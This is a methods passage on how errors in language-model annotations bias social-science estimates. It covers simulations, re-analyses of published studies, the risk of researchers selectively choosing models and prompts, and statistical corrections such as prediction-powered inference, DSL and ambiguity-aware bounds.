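Labeling errors also bias regressions, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023). Fang and colleagues add that random error usually weakens the associations a researcher finds, while systematic error can also distort their direction.

Even random error can greatly bias an estimate when the labels are the explanatory variable and the concept is rare. Suppose a study tests whether fear appeals get more shares than other posts. If 3 per cent of posts are fear appeals and the model has the sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95 used above, only 36 per cent of the posts it marks are real fear appeals. The other 64 per cent shrink the estimated effect to about a third of its true size.

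In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records to compare the two kinds of error. Three simulated annotators recorded whether each patient had a bad reaction to a drug, and a logistic regression estimated the drug's effect. The true coefficient was 1.0.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips 15 per cent of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
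| Misses 25 per cent of reactions among treated patients, 1 per cent among the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3 per cent of reactions among treated patients, 30 per cent among the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

In Yang and Wang's simulation, the least accurate annotator came closest to the truth and was wrong in a predictable direction. The other two had nearly identical accuracy but erred in opposite directions. Yang and Wang chose the error rates to make this point, so the simulation shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

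### Published studies with new labels

Yang and Wang also replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from language models. One was a randomized trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American pupils, in which trained raters had scored the pupils' essays. The original effect was 0.44. Eight language models scored the same essays, and all eight gave a positive and significant effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Closer agreement with the raters did not always bring the estimate closer to the original. GPT-OSS-120B correlated best with the raters (0.73) but gave a modest effect, while Gemma 3 27B gave the largest effect with a correlation of 0.65.

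The other study originally found that Russian state television news credits officials with good economic news and blames outside forces for the bad. Labels from some models reproduced this pattern, while labels from others suggested that the news tends to blame officials for bad news. *Two Wrongs, No Right* warns that researchers who switch models halfway through a project face the same danger, since one model may lean towards lenient labels and another towards neutral ones.

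*Enhancing LLM-Based Text Classification in Political Science* (Liu and Shi, 2024) re-analyses advertisements from the 2018 US elections and is the closest case to campaign negativity. Fowler and colleagues had compared each candidate's advertising on Facebook and on television and found that the Facebook advertisements were less negative. (Liu and Shi state this finding in reverse, which does not affect their comparison of labels.) Research assistants had sorted the advertisements into those that promote a candidate, attack an opponent or contrast the two.

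Liu and Shi sampled 3,000 of the coded advertisements, of which 2,374 promoted, 448 contrasted and 178 attacked. Two inexpensive models labelled each advertisement, and a further step with a stronger model settled the disagreements. F1 was about 0.93 for "promote", 0.55 for "attack" and 0.50 for "contrast". Liu and Shi then reran the original regression with the models' labels. The estimated difference between Facebook and television was close to the estimate from human labels for promotion, but clearly different for attack and contrast, the categories of interest in a study of negativity.

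They then dropped every advertisement on which the two models disagreed. F1 rose to about 0.80 for "attack" and 0.76 for "contrast", and the regressions on human and model labels gave nearly the same results. They take this as a sign that noisy human labels caused much of the earlier discrepancy, and some labels do look arbitrary. For one advertisement that criticised "career politicians" and ended with a candidate's web address, the human coder chose "contrast", one model "promote" and the other "attack".

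Dropping the disputed advertisements is a doubtful remedy, though, because the estimates from human labels also changed when those advertisements were removed, most of all for "contrast". The advertisements that models disagree on are probably those that mix praise and criticism, so removing them changes the question from how candidates advertise to how they advertise when their tone is obvious.

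### Wrong conclusions across 2,361 hypotheses

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such changes happen. They had 18 models label texts for 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets, including party manifestos, tweets and survey answers, with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether the share of texts in some category differs between two groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They ran each test as a logistic regression, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, and counted the model's result as wrong if it differed from the human one in significance or direction.

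Their main figure, which they call the risk of LLM hacking, is 31 per cent for the best models and about 50 per cent for the smallest. It is an average of two error rates, not a share of the 2,361 hypotheses. For GPT-4o, the best model in the study, the calculation is as follows.

- Where the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26 per cent of the time.
- Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32 per cent of the time and reversed it 4 per cent of the time.
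- The risk is (26 + 32 + 4) / 2, or 31 per cent.

Random labels had a risk of 53 per cent by the same measure, so the smallest models were hardly better than chance. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the effect size was within 10 per cent of the one found with human labels in only 2.7 per cent of cases.

Good scores on the labels gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, a set-up with a weighted F1 of 0.93 still had a risk of 50 per cent. As with the European Parliament posts, weighted F1 can be high while the model does badly on the category that matters. Agreement among the human coders did not predict the risk.

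Some of these "wrong" conclusions are less serious than they sound, because the human-labelled regression is itself an estimate and a change from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 may mean little. Errors were most common in such borderline cases, where the rate approached 70 per cent. But strong effects also disappeared or reversed, and Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. They removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so a real corpus is probably harder to label. However, all 18 models are now old, and larger models did better in their data, so current ones probably carry a lower risk.

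A dishonest researcher could choose the model and prompt to reach wrong conclusions far more often than 31 per cent of the time. For 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1 per cent of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3 per cent. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, a researcher could still have invented a difference in 69.7 per cent of cases and hidden one in 68.1 per cent.

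Trying many models and prompts is partly an ordinary multiple-testing problem. Seven models with five prompts give 35 combinations, and 35 independent tests at the 5 per cent level would yield at least one false positive 83 per cent of the time. With language models, however, each attempt costs little, and readers see only the one plausible model and prompt reported in the finished paper. Baumann and colleagues therefore want researchers to register the model, prompt and settings before labelling and to report every combination they tried.

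### Subtracting the model's error

Even honest researchers need to correct for the errors that remain in a model's labels. The simplest way is to measure the model's average error on a random sample that people have also coded, then subtract it from the model's estimate. Suppose a model marks 30 per cent of 10,000 posts as negative. Coders and the model both label a further 500 posts, drawn at random from the same corpus. The model marks 150 of these as negative and the coders mark 125, so the model's share is 5 percentage points too high and the corrected share is 25 per cent.

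Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this idea, which has long existed in survey sampling, into a general method. For a share or an average, the estimate is

corrected share = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Here f is the model's label (1 or 0) and y is the coders' label. The first sum runs over the N posts that only the model labelled, and the second over the n posts that the coders labelled too. The 95 per cent confidence interval is

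corrected share ± 1.96 × √(σ²(f − y) / n + σ²(f) / N)

where σ²(f − y) is the variance of the model's errors and σ²(f) is the variance of its labels. Because N is large, the width depends mostly on the errors. Suppose the model and the coders disagree on 45 of the 500 posts, with 35 marked only by the model and 10 only by the coders.

| Method | Estimated share | 95 per cent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
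| Model labels on 10,000 posts, uncorrected | 30% | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| 500 human labels alone | 25% | 21.2% to 28.8% |
| Both, with the correction | 25% | 22.3% to 27.7% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and the most misleading. The corrected interval is about as narrow as one from 960 human labels, so adding the model's labels narrows it as much as about 460 more human labels would.

A poor model can make the corrected interval wider than the one from human labels alone. If the model disagreed with the coders on 125 of the 500 posts, the corrected interval would reach 4.5 points either way, compared with 3.8 for the human labels. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this problem by weighting the model's labels according to how good they are.

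*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the correction is valid only if the researcher generates the predictions independently of the data used for inference. A researcher who used the 500 coded posts to develop the prompt therefore needs a new coded sample, just as they would for a test set.

A comparison between parties also needs a separate correction for each party. In the opening example with a specificity of 0.85 for party B, the model's estimated share is 1 point too low for A and 10 points too high for B. If the parties send equally many messages, the average error is 4.5 points. Subtracting that average from both shares leaves the gap at 9 points, while correcting each party separately restores it to 20.

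### Correcting a regression

Design-based supervised learning (DSL) extends the same idea to regressions in which the labels are the outcome. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*.

1. The researcher draws a sample of texts for expert coding, with a known probability π for every text. Coding 500 of 10,000 at random makes π equal to 0.05.
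2. The researcher splits the corpus into, say, five parts. For each part, a statistical model learns from the expert-coded texts in the other four to predict the expert label from the language model's label and facts about the text, such as its party.
3. Every text gets a corrected outcome, which replaces its label.
4. The researcher runs the planned regression on the corrected outcomes.

The formula for step 3 is

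Ỹ = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

where g is the prediction from step 2, Y is the expert label, and R is 1 if an expert coded the text and 0 if not. Suppose g is 0.8 for some post. If no expert coded it, its corrected outcome is 0.8. If an expert coded it as negative, the outcome is 0.8 + 20 × 0.2, or 4.8, and if the expert coded it as not negative, it is 0.8 − 20 × 0.8, or −15.2.

These values make sense only when averaged over many posts, not as individual yes-or-no labels. Each coded post represents 20 posts, so its error counts 20 times. Averaged over many posts, the corrections cancel the mistakes in g, however bad g is. This guarantee comes from the random sampling, which the researcher controls, and requires no assumption about why the model errs.

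Egami and colleagues show that the correction matters even when labels are accurate. In their simulation with labels that were 90 per cent accurate, the uncorrected 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true value in only 40 of 100 studies, instead of the expected 95. They also estimated category shares in real datasets of about 500 texts each, using labels from an open model and 100 human labels for the correction. The table gives the errors for three of these datasets in percentage points.

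| Task | Model's accuracy | How often the uncorrected interval contains the truth | Typical error, uncorrected | Typical error, 100 human labels alone | Typical error, DSL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 0.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 67.2% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 0.0% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

DSL's intervals contained the true value 94 to 96 per cent of the time on all three tasks. For toxicity, the model was so inaccurate that its labels added almost nothing to the human ones. For emotion, estimates from the uncorrected labels were slightly closer to the true value on average than DSL's, because their bias happened to be small. But a researcher can't know that the bias is small without human labels, and the uncorrected intervals were still too narrow.

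### What the corrections cost

Correcting for label errors widens confidence intervals, so some findings lose their significance. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used one language model both to score how partisan news segments were and to mark eight rhetorical strategies in them, so shared errors could have created an association between partisanship and the strategies. A DSL check with 250 human-coded segments gave largely the same results with larger standard errors, but two stylistic strategies, already the weakest predictors, were no longer significant.

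*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) used only 75 human labels to correct a regression of politicians' emotional arousal on whether they belonged to the government or the opposition. The correction tended to move the estimate towards the one from fully human-labelled data. This is encouraging, but it is a single application.

In Baumann and colleagues' tests, mixing human and model labels without a correction gave false positives in 30 to 38 per cent of cases. DSL and a related method reduced that rate sharply but missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk of error was about 20 per cent, lower than with any method that used a model.

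That last result seems to contradict Egami and colleagues, who found that DSL beat human labels alone. The size of the corpora probably explains part of the difference. Baumann and colleagues' datasets had at most about 10,000 texts, and the human sample could make up as much as 70 per cent of a dataset, which is close to the full set of human labels that served as the truth. With millions of tweets and 1,000 human labels, a good model can add far more information. For a corpus of 2,000 posts, coding half of them by hand may well be better.

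Researchers can estimate how many human labels they need before they start. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this and warns that treating predictions as real labels makes a study look more powerful than it is. In the example of the 10,000 posts, an interval of plus or minus 2 points would take about 1,050 human labels with the correction and 1,800 without the model.

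The sampling has to be random, but posts can have different probabilities of selection. To study fear appeals, a researcher could code one in five of the posts that a model flags and one in fifty of the rest, chosen at random, then enter those probabilities in the DSL formula. Coding only the flagged posts would break the method, since the others would have no chance of selection. Labels from an earlier election wouldn't work either, because those posts weren't sampled from the current corpus.

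The original version of DSL covers labels used as outcomes. The television study also applied the method to its predictors, and Fang and colleagues provide worked examples for a labelled predictor using two free packages, ppi_py and dsl.

### When a text has no single right label

Both corrections treat the human label as the truth, so the coders' mistakes carry over into the result. Better coders would make fewer mistakes, but they can't determine a single correct label for a text when the codebook supports two. For such texts, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends the range of estimates mentioned earlier and calls its two ends ambiguity-aware bounds.

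If 200 of 1,000 posts are clearly negative and 60 are ambiguous, the share lies between 20 and 26 per cent. Reading a whole corpus for ambiguity would be too much work, so Nakamura, Tan and Yean use disagreement among several models as a stand-in and correct it with a random sample that people have reviewed:

Ã = Â + (S / π) × (A − Â)

Â records whether the models' disagreement marks a text as ambiguous, A is the human judgement, and S is 1 for reviewed texts. This is the DSL formula applied to ambiguity instead of negativity. If the models' disagreement marks 12 per cent of posts as ambiguous and the reviewed sample shows that this is 4 points too high, the estimate is 8 per cent. The advice to reviewers is to call a text ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another defensible label, because missing an ambiguous text makes the range too narrow.

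They applied the bounds to the climate-security study, one of the 14 they had replicated, which compares countries' speeches at the United Nations. Of 200 randomly chosen speech segments, the reviewers judged 24 ambiguous. One of these segments called climate change a grave threat to humankind's survival but did not mention the Security Council. The study's definition requires both existential language and a role for the Council. Seven open models then labelled all 4,525 segments. The uncorrected regression and DSL both gave fairly precise estimates. The ambiguity-aware bounds were much wider, and some defensible ways of labelling the ambiguous segments reversed the sign of a coefficient.

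The bounds for a regression are very conservative because they assign each ambiguous text whichever label moves the estimate furthest. Suppose party A is clearly negative in 40 per cent of its messages and party B in 20 per cent, and another 5 per cent of each party's messages are ambiguous. The bounds on the gap are then 15 and 25 points. The lower bound counts all of B's ambiguous messages as negative and none of A's, which no coder applying one rule to both parties would do. If a coder counts all the ambiguous messages as negative, or none of them, the gap is 20 points.

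It is therefore useful to also recode the ambiguous texts under each plausible rule. This gives a narrower range than the full bounds when the two parties' ambiguous messages are alike, but the full bounds also cover the case where the messages are ambiguous for different reasons. If the estimate keeps the same sign throughout the full bounds, the finding does not depend on how the borderline cases are coded. If it keeps the same sign only across the recodings, the finding depends on applying the same rule to both parties, a choice the researcher can state and defend in the codebook.
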